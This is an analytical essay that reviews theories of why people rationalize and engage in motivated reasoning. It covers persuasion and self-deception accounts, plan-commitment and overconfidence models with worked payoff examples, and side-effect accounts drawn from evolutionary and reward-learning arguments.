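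Whether self-deception benefits someone depends on how good listeners are at catching lies. Suppose a man gains 10 if his listener believes a false story and loses 20 if she doesn't. If she catches deliberate liars 30% of the time, he can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 from telling it. If he believes the story himself, and she then catches him only 10% of the time, he can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Believing it adds 6, so he benefits overall if the false belief does him less than 6 worth of harm in the rest of his life. But if she catches only 12% of deliberate liars, he can expect 6.4 without believing the story, and believing it adds just 0.6.

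The argument therefore works only if listeners often recognise liars by their manner and punish them, and if false beliefs do fairly little harm to the people who hold them. A listener who checks the facts can catch a false claim even when the speaker believes it. Trivers points out that strangers have to rely on general signs of lying, while people who know the speaker can compare his manner with how he usually behaves. Self-deception should therefore help a speaker most with people who know him, but those people also have the most opportunities to find out what really happened.

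Several critics thought von Hippel and Trivers had underestimated the harm self-deception does. Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, argued that people who cannot see their own deceit are likely to be worse at seeing other people's. A man who has never noticed himself inventing an excuse may not recognise when someone else invents one. In the worked example above, this would count as part of the harm that has to stay below 6.

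McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec say in *Protesting too much* that the theory neglects both the moral discomfort of deceiving people and whether listeners find self-deceivers credible. If self-deception were common, listeners would have reason to stop treating sincerity as a sign of truth, and sincere speakers would lose their advantage. McKay and colleagues also note that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they think. This fits D'Cruz's suggestion that many people who rationalize are half pretending. Such people may still show some of the signs that give liars away.

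Mercier also disagreed with von Hippel and Trivers. In a 2011 commentary, *Self-deception*, he argued that biased beliefs can make it harder for people to get their message across, and that self-deception can make a lie more damaging to a relationship. A deliberate liar knows which of his statements are false, so he can drop the story or own up before it does more harm. Mercier thinks the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe are by-products of other things, including the one-sidedness of reasoning.

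So a person can accept either theory without the other, although Cushman groups them together. Mercier and Sperber's typical speaker, like the woman at the well, already believes her conclusion and wants good arguments for it, while von Hippel and Trivers's has something to hide. The manager and most of the people in standard examples of rationalization are more like the second speaker.

### Predictable partners and loyal members

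Other social explanations do not involve persuasion. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, propose that people who rationalize are easier to predict and therefore more attractive to cooperate with. People usually predict what others will do from what those others believe and want. This works badly for someone whose habits conflict with his opinions. If he changes his opinions to fit his habits, his friends can predict his behavior from what he tells them.

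The dog walker who talks himself into a terror of the river is much less of a problem for this proposal than for Cushman's, since anyone can guess that a terrified man will avoid the river. But his neighbours could already have guessed this from seeing him take the road every morning. They learn more from his stated fear than from his habit only in new situations, such as when they are deciding whether to invite him on a boat. Even then, it helps them only if he really will refuse, so his new fear has to influence what he does as well as what he says.

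Stanford and colleagues cite two sets of experiments as evidence that people will give up accuracy for coherence. In one, by Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto, an argument that changed people's minds about whether the death penalty is morally right also changed their minds about whether it deters crime. In the other, their own, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, though the child's situation was the same. These findings show that moral judgements affect factual beliefs, but not that this makes people easier to predict or helps them gain partners. People in the second set were also judging someone else's conduct rather than rationalizing their own.

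Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle, and separately Neil Levy, also suggested in commentaries on Cushman's paper that rationalization helps people act together. Cushman welcomes this and adds that people with a joint project need shared goals, which are easier to agree on once everyone has put their habits and hunches into words. Reasons can also be more useful to a listener than instructions. If a friend says "Eat these cookies!", someone with a peanut allergy might eat them and have a reaction. If he says "I eat these because I love the peanuts in them", she knows to avoid them. His reason helps her even if it isn't what made him eat the cookies, as long as they do contain peanuts.

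Accuracy matters much less if the benefit is belonging to a group. In another commentary on Cushman's paper, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues argue that in some settings the function of a belief is to keep a person in good standing with the people around her. A party member may lose favour if she looks into an apparently corrupt deal instead of accepting her leader's excuse for it. They point out that before the 2012 American presidential election, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to expect electoral fraud, but after Barack Obama won, Republicans were more likely to believe it had taken place. They think this belief let Republicans keep a good opinion of their own side.

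That reading is plausible, but the evidence shows only that people's beliefs favoured their group. To show that the beliefs are useful, researchers would have to find that members who hold them get better treatment than members who don't. They would also have to explain why it isn't enough to say the right things in public. The reasons von Hippel and Trivers give for sincerity could explain this, if group members are good at spotting people who are only pretending to agree.

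### Is it useful for others to share one's beliefs?

Mercier and Sperber's explanation of one-sided reasoning assumes that speakers gain when they persuade listeners of their views. Dogramaci argues that they generally don't. Suppose a woman persuades her neighbours that she is right about where to find good food. They may bring back enough for everyone, or they may leave less for her. She would benefit if she could make them believe whatever suited her, but one-sided reasoning only gives her arguments for what she already believes, which she may do better to keep to herself.

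Dogramaci divides the cases by whether the speaker or her listener has the better evidence. If they have the same evidence and still disagree, either is equally likely to have misjudged it, so persuading him doesn't make him better informed on average. If she knows that she has more evidence, she can simply tell him what it is. If she has more without knowing it, a policy of always pressing her own view would help, but it would also make her press that view when she has less. Dogramaci grants that an argument might reveal which of them knows more, but he thinks this benefit is too small to explain such a widespread bias.

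Mercier read a draft and replied that both sides do best if they start by assuming they are right and then let their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci asks why that should work better than giving some ground as soon as a sensible person disagrees.

*The Enigma of Reason* gives a possible answer in a story about two engineers designing a bridge. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could study the advantages and drawbacks of both designs. But if each argues only for their own, each has to find only half as many arguments, and they can then judge the results together. Since evaluating an argument is easier than thinking of one, they reach the same conclusion with less work.

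Dogramaci thinks that this may be true of bridges but not of most everyday choices, where the relevant considerations are easy to find and people usually miss them because they are biased. He adds that it doesn't explain why a mind would be better at making one case than at making two. The story also works only if Ella and Dick want the same thing and give way to the better argument. People who live and work together often want the same thing, so the answer may apply to much of human life, but it doesn't apply to the manager or Dana.

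However, the objection is already weaker for such people, because it concerns beliefs in general and people who rationalize are mostly defending their own conduct. A woman nearly always benefits if her neighbours think she behaved well, whereas she may or may not benefit if they share her opinions about food. The objection therefore weakens the case for the justificatory function less than the case for the argumentative one.

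Self-deception would also help to answer Dogramaci's point that what a person believes can differ from what she would like others to believe. If people tend to believe what they would benefit from others believing, as von Hippel and Trivers suppose, the two differ less often, and one-sided arguments for one's own beliefs become useful again. Mercier cannot easily use this reply, since he rejects their theory.

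Dogramaci also asks why people reason so badly alone. Human eyes detect only a narrow band of light, partly because eyes first evolved in water, which lets that band through. Poor solitary reasoning has no comparable explanation, because early humans sometimes had to think alone. A hunter deciding which valley to try would have benefited from considering the case for and against each one. Mercier and Sperber can say that persuasion mattered more, but they would need to explain why evolution could not have produced people who argue one-sidedly in company and think fairly by themselves.

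### Where this account and Cushman's disagree

Cushman thinks the persuasion theories probably explain part of what rationalization is for and his own theory explains another part. Altay and Mercier reply that the two accounts make conflicting predictions, so evidence should be able to favour one of them.

An audience should strongly affect how often people rationalize and what they say if they do it for their reputations, but should matter much less if they do it to make better decisions. Altay and Mercier cite experiments in which people rationalized public actions more than private ones. On Mercier and Sperber's theory, some rationalization should still occur in private, because people who are alone also rehearse for arguments they may have later. The two accounts differ over how large the effect of an audience should be, and neither gives a figure.

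The two accounts also differ about accuracy. Cushman's account requires that rationalization usually leads people to true beliefs and useful desires, while on the reputational account people may end up with false beliefs whenever these are more acceptable to others. Altay and Mercier point to classic experiments in which people who had done a boring task came to think it wasn't so boring, and others in which people who had to justify a choice chose something more defensible but less sensible. Cushman answers that psychologists design such experiments so that any rationalization will be a mistake. To settle this, researchers would have to study people explaining habits and customs that work.

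Another of Altay and Mercier's arguments seems weaker. They say that dissonance experiments change only explicit beliefs, which people can share, and that a process for improving decisions should also change implicit attitudes. But Cushman would also expect explicit beliefs to change most, because he thinks those are the beliefs that rationalization improves.

The third disagreement is about other animals. Many species have instincts and habits and face complicated decisions, so if rationalizing improved decisions, Altay and Mercier would expect other species to do it too. They think only humans rationalize, because only humans have to manage their reputations in this way. Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, similarly describe humans as "the rationalizing animal". Cushman could reply that an animal gains from rationalizing only if it does a lot of planning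 with explicit beliefs, and that humans do far more such planning than other species.

Humans may not be the only animals that rationalize. Cushman cites an experiment by Louisa Egan and colleagues in which monkeys, like people, changed their preferences to match choices they had already made. If that counts as rationalization, then rationalization cannot have evolved only to persuade others, since monkeys do not give each other reasons. But if rationalization requires reasons, the monkeys were not rationalizing, and the experiment shows only that preferences can change after a choice without reasons.

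## The argument that biased reasons keep an agent to its plans

People might also benefit from one-sided reasons when there is nobody to persuade. A woman who signs up for a two-year evening course will have dozens of chances to drop out, and she will sometimes want to. If she has come to think more highly of the course since choosing it, she is more likely to finish.

This proposal rests on two claims. The first, that people do better if they don't keep reopening settled questions, is fairly easy to defend. The second, that biased beliefs help them leave those questions alone, is harder to defend because people may be able to stick to their plans without believing anything false.

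### Why it helps to leave a decision alone

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of waiting to decide until it is time to act. One reason is that thinking takes time, and people often have little of it at that point. Another is that they need to coordinate their actions with other people and with the rest of their own plans. Bratman imagines that he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has settled this, he can arrange to see a friend that afternoon, rule out the afternoon limousine to the airport because it would clash, and let his wife plan to meet him. These arrangements would be of little use if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

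For plans to be useful, an agent must therefore keep to them despite some new information. Suppose a man decides to go to the theatre and hears on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. He would gain 5 more units of utility from the quartet than from the play, but lose 8 by working this out and rearranging his evening. He should go to the play, though he would have chosen the quartet if he had no plan yet. He can't do this calculation every time, because the calculation is itself a form of deliberation. People instead rely on habits that determine when they reconsider, and Bratman considers such a habit reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run.

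None of this requires the man to be wrong about anything. He can suspect that the quartet is better and go to the play anyway.

Temptation is a different threat to plans. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. A smoker resolves to quit because she knows she will want a cigarette in the morning. That morning, she may think, correctly, that one cigarette will do her hardly any harm and give her a lot of pleasure. The same will be true of the next one, so if she judges each cigarette on its merits, she will never quit.

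Holton argues that people use willpower mainly to refuse to reconsider. A smoker who has resolved to quit can remind herself of her resolution, but if she suspends it to reconsider, her desire is likely to decide the question. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either reward did far worse than those who couldn't. Many of those who waited avoided looking at the cookies or sang to themselves, and one took a nap. Holton also cites experiments as evidence that willpower tires like a muscle. A later replication by many laboratories cast doubt on that evidence, but Holton himself said the experiments he cited didn't show that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

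A false belief might help the smoker. If she thinks that she will never give up unless she refuses this cigarette, she has a strong reason to refuse it. Holton points out that this belief is hard to justify, because many people give up only after several attempts, but he expects those who hold it to be strongly motivated. The exaggerated belief protects her plan against the accurate thought that one cigarette does little harm.

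### Favouring the option already chosen

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones think that people routinely produce helpful exaggerations of this kind. In their action-based model of dissonance, beliefs and attitudes dispose people to act. Conflicting thoughts pull a person towards different actions, so he hesitates or goes back and forth. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2020), in *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function*, propose that people reduce dissonance to act effectively, by protecting whichever thought they are most committed to and adjusting the others to fit it.

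Suppose a nurse has offers from two hospitals, one close to home and one that pays better. Until she decides, she benefits from comparing them fairly. Once she has accepted the job close to home, thinking about the higher salary reminds her of a reason to take the job she turned down. If she comes to care less about money, she can get on with the new job.

Cushman wrote that dissonance theory describes a mechanism without explaining why it evolved. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones reply that their model explains why. They accept Cushman's theory for the cases that Bem's self-perception theory covers, but use their own for cases of dissonance. Their model doesn't require the new beliefs to be true. They think it is often best to commit fully to a decision and pursue it without hesitation, even if another option would have been slightly better.

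The word "slightly" matters here. If the nurse's two offers are about equally good, she loses little by exaggerating the merits of one, and she may gain a lot by no longer wavering. If the other job was much better, she would do well to notice this while she can still change her mind. The commentary does not explain what would keep the bias small when the stakes are high, or why the bias should outlast its usefulness. The nurse may still undervalue money five years later, when she negotiates her next salary. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones cite experiments in which people who are more inclined to pursue goals change their attitudes more after committing themselves. This supports a link between dissonance and action, but it doesn't show that the change in attitude improves what people do.

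### When overconfidence pays

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole work out more exactly when a false belief would help. They assume that people give too much weight to the present. Suppose a task would take a woman 30 units of effort on Monday and give her a 0.4 chance of a benefit worth 100 later. On the Friday before, she thinks the task is worth doing, because the expected benefit of 40 outweighs the effort. On Monday, only the effort is immediate. If she halves the value of future benefits, the expected benefit falls to 20, so she quits. If she believed that her chance was 0.65, it would be 32.5, and she would go ahead.

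In general, let c be the cost, V the payoff, p the chance of success and β the weight that she gives to the future at the moment of effort. Leaving out ordinary discounting, she wants in advance to do the task if

p > c / V

but when the time comes she does it only if

p > c / (βV)

With these numbers, the two thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. On Friday the cost and the payoff are both in the future, so she halves both, and her impatience makes no difference until Monday.

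Overconfidence helps her only if her true chance is between the two thresholds. Above 0.6, she would do the task anyway, and below 0.3, she shouldn't do it. If her true chance is 0.2, believing that it is 0.65 leads her to spend 30 for an expected payoff of 20, so she loses 10. If half of her tasks had a 0.4 chance of success and half had a 0.2 chance, and she believed the chance was 0.65 every time, her gains and losses would cancel out.

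She may not have to believe anything unreasonable. Suppose her chance is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and she could take a test to find out which. Without the test, she puts her chance at the average, 0.65, and does the task. If she takes the test and learns her chance is 0.4, she quits and misses an expected gain of 10. Learning that it is 0.9 would change nothing, so avoiding the test leaves her better off by 5 on average. Bénabou and Tirole note that someone who isn't confident enough to start should take the test, because she has no motivation to lose and good news might give her some.

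If the bad news has already arrived, she can try to forget it. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can influence what they remember, for example by dwelling on praise, and know that they do it. Suppose she forgets all bad news and knows she does. When she remembers none, she can conclude only that her chance is either 0.4 or 0.9, so she puts it at 0.65 and does the task. Her self-deception works even though she allows for her forgetting.

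The same habit makes her doubt good news. If bad news comes three times out of four, remembering no bad news leaves her with an estimate of only 0.525. She therefore quits even when her chance is really 0.9, and loses an expected gain of 60. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that looking on the bright side can benefit people with weak willpower who face very difficult tasks. People with more willpower and moderately difficult tasks do better to be honest with themselves, though they may still deceive themselves. Charles Darwin seems to have chosen honesty. He immediately wrote down any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

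The model also predicts when people will play down their own ability. A student who only needs to pass an exam may stop working if he feels confident, so it helps him to attribute his earlier good marks to luck. Someone who only enjoyed thinking well of himself would have no reason to do this. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing tasks in which confidence encourages effort with tasks in which it reduces it.

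Their argument shows that a biased belief can be useful to someone who knows she is biased, but not that people's overconfidence mostly falls in the range where it helps. Whether it does depends on how often people face tasks that are worth doing but hard to start, compared with tasks they should leave alone.

### Perseverance without false belief

In *Grit*, the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul (2019) defend a milder kind of bias, if it is a bias at all. They observe that people often abandon difficult goals because they stop expecting to succeed, not because they give in to temptation. A novelist who receives her tenth rejection has some evidence that she lacks the ability. Most successful novelists are rejected many times, but so are far more people who never succeed. A novelist who drops each project as soon as something else looks more promising will rarely finish anything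 hard.

Morton and Paul answer that there is often more than one reasonable standard for how much evidence a person needs before she changes her mind. When there is, they think she may use one that suits her goals. A student who hasn't chosen a subject might rule out English after one terrible essay. Once she has committed to physics, she can reasonably require much more than one bad exam before she concludes that she isn't good enough.

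She still takes the exam as a sign that she needs to study differently, and she keeps it in mind. If bad results pile up, at some point she lowers her expectations sharply. The higher standard applies only to evidence that arrives after she commits herself, so an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, can't make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one.

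This would sometimes help the woman with the Monday task. If she had good grounds for believing that her chance was 0.65, and a setback now suggests to an onlooker that it is 0.4, she may be entitled to keep her estimate for a while. But if the evidence clearly shows that her chance is 0.4, she isn't entitled to keep the higher estimate, even though she would still benefit from believing it.

Some philosophers, such as Dogramaci, deny that the same evidence can support different reasonable conclusions. If they are right, the physics student is only mildly irrational, and her irrationality may still be useful. If Morton and Paul are right, she isn't biased at all. In either case, she can persevere without the large distortions people usually associate with rationalization.

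Morton and Paul add that perseverance doesn't suit everyone's circumstances. A student from a poor family who stays in a class he is failing could lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would only get a bad mark. The poorer student may do better to keep watching for signs of failure even after he has committed himself. If so, a fixed tendency to discount bad news would help some people and harm others.

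### Reasons for giving up

People rationalize to abandon their plans as well as to keep them. Holton wrote in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" (quoted in Liberman, *Reconsidering Resolutions*, 2016). A smoker who is trying to quit may decide that this is a bad week to give up before she reaches for a cigarette, and so may not think she is doing something foolish.

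Metapsychology's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* describes a study by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller that Holton uses as evidence. Children could take a less appealing sweet immediately or wait for one they liked better. When the two were close in value, children who were strongly tempted began to think less of the one they were waiting for. This is a problem for the argument that biased reasons protect plans. When options are close in value, favouring the chosen one should be useful and do little harm, yet the children's preferences shifted against the plan. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones could say that the children were no longer most committed to waiting. But if people protect whatever they are most committed to at the moment, they will protect a plan only while it is their strongest commitment.

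People can also sabotage themselves with excuses made in advance, which D'Cruz raised as an objection to Cushman. For example, a man trying to save money tells himself that he deserves a holiday after a hard year. He finds this reason good enough to break his own rule, and he can use it again next year.

People also sabotage themselves to protect a belief. In experiments that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people with fragile confidence chose to take a drug that would impair their performance on an intelligence test. Others prepare badly or set goals they are almost sure to miss. Their failures are then not evidence of their ability. This follows from the model, since the woman who gained by avoiding the test might accept a small loss to make its result meaningless, and the loss can be worthwhile if she needs her confidence for later tasks. But people then sometimes have a reason to perform badly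 in order to protect a belief that is supposed to improve their performance.

Biased reasons may keep people going for too long. Bénabou and Tirole quote a review by Mark Leary and Deborah Downs which found that people with high self-esteem persevere more after an initial failure, but also persist at unsolvable problems. Neil Levy, in his commentary on Cushman, gives the example of cults whose members often become more committed after a prophecy fails, apparently to explain why they have given so much. Suppose that the woman with a 0.2 chance of success faces the same task every month. Her expected loss is 10 if she gives up after the first attempt, but 120 if she explains away each failure and keeps trying for a year.

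### Would a rule do as well?

All these problems arise because the person's beliefs are wrong, so it would be better to get the benefit without the error. On Friday, the woman could adopt a rule that she will do whatever she has decided when Monday comes. If she knows her true chances and keeps the rule, she does the task with a 0.4 chance and gains 10, and she never takes on the one with a 0.2 chance. Overconfidence would gain her the same 10 on the first task and lose her 10 on the second.

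Morton and Paul reject a rule against reconsidering after setbacks, because someone who refuses to think again about a failing project can't tell when to stop, and someone who ignores discouraging evidence can't use it to improve. They accept that such a rule may be right for temptation. The smoker learns nothing about the merits of quitting smoking from wanting a cigarette, whereas the novelist may learn something from her tenth rejection. After setbacks, the physics student's higher standard of evidence helps her persist much as a rule would, but still lets her give up.

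People may not be able to keep the rule, however. In his book, Holton described a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and a second that stops temptation from changing the person's judgement about the first. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. If the smoker can persuade herself that this is a bad week to give up, she can also persuade herself that this is a good time to reconsider. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) similarly argues that any extra reasons a person has for sticking to her resolutions may not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

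This leaves some room for biased beliefs. Someone who sincerely thinks that her chance is 0.65 doesn't need a rule on Monday, because she already wants to do the task. She also avoids the effort of resisting temptation, which could otherwise cancel the gain of 10. But her belief is no safer from temptation than a rule would be. If wanting to stay in bed can lead her to believe that the rule doesn't apply today, it can also lead her to believe that the task is hopeless.

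Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and personal rules*, offer another explanation of how people keep rules. People remember their past motives poorly, so they judge their willpower by what they have done. A dieter who eats one dessert may lose confidence that she can keep to any diet, which gives her a reason to refuse it. Excuses weaken that reason, because if she decides that desserts at weddings don't count, she can eat one there without thinking less of her willpower. Bénabou and Tirole warn that people may make their rules too rigid, as in miserliness and workaholism. Announcing a plan can also help a person keep it, since it puts her reputation at stake.

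A rule is better than a biased belief for someone who can keep it, so the argument needs a reason why evolution would have given people the bias instead of a firmer habit of sticking to their decisions. Perhaps the bias came first. An animal presumably can't resolve to ignore its later desires, but it could come to like what it has chosen, as Egan's monkeys seemed to do. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones take such findings as a sign that dissonance evolved long ago. An early origin might explain why people's preferences shift after a choice, but not why they also produce arguments for what they chose.

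## The rival view that motivated reasoning is a side effect

People also find reasons for breaking their plans when nobody else is involved. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a LessWrong essay, John Wentworth (2026) imagines playing the strategy game Civ all evening. At ten o'clock he knows he should get ready for bed, but he tells himself that he hasn't reached a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't make much difference.

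Wentworth argues against the theory that people engage in motivated reasoning because it helps them negotiate with others. He cites a player who has no one to persuade and whose excuse works against his own plan. Wentworth grants that the theory fits some cases. A man who promised to collect his partner at six, and stays talking for two more hours, will defend himself better if he thinks he was right to stay. But people often make excuses when they would plainly do better to apologise. Wentworth also doubts that anyone would have predicted the player's case from the theory, even if one could say that the player is justifying himself to an imaginary audience.

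These examples are weaker evidence against an adaptive account than they seem, because a trait can evolve without being useful every time. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) point out in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* that fear of snakes evolved even though it doesn't prevent every snakebite. It only had to help on average. A tendency that evolved for arguments with other people could also operate in a man alone at his computer.

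### An old planner and a new one

Wentworth thinks that motivated reasoning has always done people more harm than good, and that they have it as a side effect of something useful. In his model, people evaluate plans in two ways. The older way, which other animals share, favours whatever will feel good soon. The newer way takes account of distant consequences, reputation and what a person has learned is right. He thinks this general-purpose planning evolved recently, and more or less only in humans.

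The short-range process tries one output after another on the rest of the brain until something leads to a pleasant result. Once people have a long-range planner, those outputs include thoughts that can change the planner's decision. At ten o'clock the man's long-range planner favours going to bed, which would end the fun. The short-range process keeps producing thoughts until "half an hour won't matter" changes that decision, and he plays another turn. Neither process evolved to deceive him. The short-range process works as it always did, but it can now get around his better judgement as well as other obstacles.

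If this is right, people should reason in a biased way whenever an immediate pleasure conflicts with their considered judgement, whether or not anyone is listening. That fits the smoker who decides that this is a bad week to give up, and people who won't apologise, since admitting fault is immediately unpleasant. It fits much less well with the reasons people find for keeping their plans. The woman who comes to think more highly of her evening course is helping her long-range planner and giving up a comfortable night at home.

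A reader of the essay raised another difficulty. Gamblers think their next lottery ticket is worth more than it costs, and competitors overrate their chances of winning, though neither seems to gain anything in the short term. The belief itself may feel good, but if that is enough of a reward, Wentworth no longer needs two planners to explain the bias, because a single process that prefers pleasant thoughts would explain it.

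### Reward learning in the wrong place

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, begins by asking why people see things they would rather not see. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if reward shaped the visual system as it shapes habits, people would learn to stop recognising lions and would be eaten. Alexander infers that the parts of the brain that control behaviour learn from reward, while those that handle perception mostly don't.

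The division isn't sharp, because finding things out takes action. Someone who glimpses a large yellowish blob has to turn his head to learn whether it is a lion, and most people would. But a man who suspects he is behind on his taxes may avoid looking at his accounts while the problem gets worse. Alexander speculates that the brain handles a task as new as taxes partly with regions that learn from reward. It can't rely on them entirely, because then the man could train himself to believe he had paid, whatever letters he got from the tax office. But if those regions did only 5% of the work, he could still learn not to check his accounts.

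On this account, people's wishes should mainly affect where they look, how long they look and how readily they excuse an unwelcome fact, and should have little effect on what they plainly see.

Several readers disputed the starting point, in comments that Alexander collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that being frightened is much better than being eaten, so a system that learned from total reward would still learn to see lions. Alexander replies with the example of an investor who checks the price of his Bitcoin every day but dies before selling any. A green up arrow pleases him and a red down arrow upsets him, and what he sees brings him no other reward or punishment. Yet he doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. This is a good reason to think that something besides later punishment keeps perception accurate. Alexander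 allows that it might be something simple, such as that a visual system couldn't misread one arrow without getting worse at everything else.

Another reader thought the speed of feedback explained the difference. A person who ignores a lion soon discovers the mistake, whereas one who ignores his taxes may not discover it for years. This explains the lion and tax examples without assuming two kinds of brain region, but it doesn't explain the arrow example.

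Alexander doesn't specify which beliefs reward will influence. He suggests that the brain may distribute new tasks, such as thinking about politics, more or less at random, which would make motivated reasoning a side effect. He also suggests that evolution may have exposed some beliefs to reward because this kept people happy, conformist and politically shrewd, in which case motivated reasoning would have a function.

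Alexander thinks his account is compatible with Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. When a reader raised that theory, he replied that it explains why people are biased but not how. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs such as setting the flexibility of a cell membrane, so he finds it hard to see how evolution could have written in a special instruction to believe self-serving things. Reward learning already existed and could produce such beliefs without one, and he thinks this is how Trivers's self-deception works.

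### Dropping unpleasant thoughts

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, agrees that wishes don't control beliefs directly. People don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash, because looking inside corrects them whatever they hope. But wishes do influence which evidence people see. If someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent searches for stories about violent socialists, reads the first fifty, and avoids dwelling on what he is doing, he will come to believe it sincerely.

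Byrnes, who writes about how the brain learns, thinks the same thing happens within a train of thought. By "valence" he means, roughly, the brain's ongoing assessment of whether a thought is good or bad. The brain keeps a thought with positive valence, which leads to other thoughts, but drops one with negative valence and tries something else. This is a good way to make plans. Someone who wants to open a coconut finds the thought of the opened coconut appealing, so he keeps it in mind and keeps looking for a way to open it.

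The same process makes it hard to look for flaws. An engineer who asks how her design might fail has to keep imagining its failure, which is unpleasant, so she tends to stop at the first excuse. Some organisations give the job to a separate "red team", whose members want to find a flaw. People also learn to avoid whatever leads to unpleasant thoughts. If good arguments against their opinions tend to produce doubt, and doubt is unpleasant, then reading those arguments becomes unpleasant too.

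Byrnes's account predicts that the bias will follow whatever a person wants, even failure. For example, a small child told to do something by himself may put on a great show of being unable to. The account also predicts less bias where mistakes quickly hurt the person who makes them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they would get wet, but a mistaken political opinion has no such immediate consequence.

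Byrnes can explain the gambler more easily than Wentworth can. Winning is pleasant to imagine, and that pleasure is enough to make the gambler think about how he might win. One of Alexander's commenters, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, expressed a similar idea as a formula, in which a thought gets attention according to its chance of being right multiplied by its value if right. A one-in-a-thousand chance of something worth 10,000 scores 10, while a 90% chance of something worth 5 scores 4.5. This explains why the gambler dwells on the jackpot, but explaining why he thinks the ticket is worth its price takes a further step, since he could daydream about winning and still know the odds.

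Anxiety is harder to explain. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, and the thoughts keep coming even though they are horrible. Byrnes treats this as an exception. He thinks anxiety holds a person's attention involuntarily, as a bad itch does, so each time the brain drops one dreadful thought it can only find another on the same subject. That is plausible, but the theory now contains one process that turns people away from unpleasant thoughts and another that keeps them there. A patient waiting for test results might put them out of his mind or think of nothing else, and to predict which, Byrnes would have to say in advance when each process is stronger.

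### When does survival show usefulness?

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Byrnes compared motivated reasoning to the "trait" of not flying. Nobody looks for a benefit to explain why humans don't fly, because not flying is the default without wings. He thinks motivated reasoning is likewise the default for a brain that plans in the way he describes.

Biologists and psychologists who study adaptation require more than this before they call a trait a side effect. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2003) argue in *Adaptationism* that researchers must first test and reject the explanations on which the trait is useful. Buss and colleagues define an adaptation as an inherited trait that spread because it helped its bearers to reproduce. The evidence for an adaptation is that it solves a particular problem so reliably and precisely that it is unlikely to be a side effect or the result of chance.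 Anyone who calls a trait a side effect should normally identify the adaptation it comes from and explain why the two go together. For instance, the belly button is what remains of the umbilical cord, and a light bulb gives off heat because producing light generates heat.

The three accounts trace the bias to different useful abilities: long-range planning, learning from reward and directing one's own thoughts. Byrnes gives the best reason why such an ability should bring the bias with it. He argues that a mind that can steer its thinking towards what seems worthwhile can also steer it away from bad news, and he expects this of any capable mind, even an artificial one. Wentworth sees a looser connection, because he thinks the two planners could in principle cooperate but there hasn't yet been enough time for that to evolve.

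Suppose that long-range planning adds 10 units of fitness and the self-deception that comes with it subtracts 2. The combination spreads because people with both are 8 units fitter than people with neither. People who could plan without deceiving themselves would be fitter still, but natural selection can favour them only if the right mutations occur, and those mutations need many generations to become common. A mutation that removed self-deception but also reduced the benefit of planning by more than 2 units would not spread. A trait's survival is therefore good evidence of its usefulness only if a mutation that removed the trait without doing greater harm was available for long enough.

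Wentworth thinks human reasoning probably still has many flaws because evolution hasn't had enough time to remove them. He reasons that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation, since cleverer ancestors would have done it sooner. The human brain has also changed quickly, and people still differ a great deal in intelligence, though cleverer people don't seem to be ill more often or need more food. His argument makes it easier to believe that a harmful bias could survive, but as he recognises, it doesn't predict motivated reasoning in particular.

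He adds that if many other mammals reasoned in this way, it would be much stronger evidence that doing so is useful, because selection would have had far longer to get rid of it. But Byrnes would expect to find the bias in other mammals even if it only did harm, because he thinks they plan in much the same way as humans and that there may be no easy alternative. He also asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse was reasoning this way.

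Yong and colleagues agree with Wentworth that only humans do this, but they infer that rationalization is an adaptation rather than a side effect. They compare it to echolocation in bats and dolphins, and argue that a trait so common in one species and missing from others probably solves a problem specific to that species. They admit that few studies have looked for rationalization in animals. Even if it is unique to humans, the inference is weak. Reading is also unique to humans and very common among them, but the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Buss and colleagues discuss, counted it among the by-products of a large brain.

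Whether the habit is useful today doesn't settle the matter either. Buss and colleagues note that a taste for fatty food probably evolved because it helped people get enough calories, though it may now harm them. A trait can also acquire a new use. Feathers may first have kept birds warm and later helped them fly. Gould and Vrba, in *Exaptation*, complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for any feature that now improves fitness. If Alexander is right, self-serving beliefs may likewise have begun as a side effect of reward learning and later helped people persuade each other.

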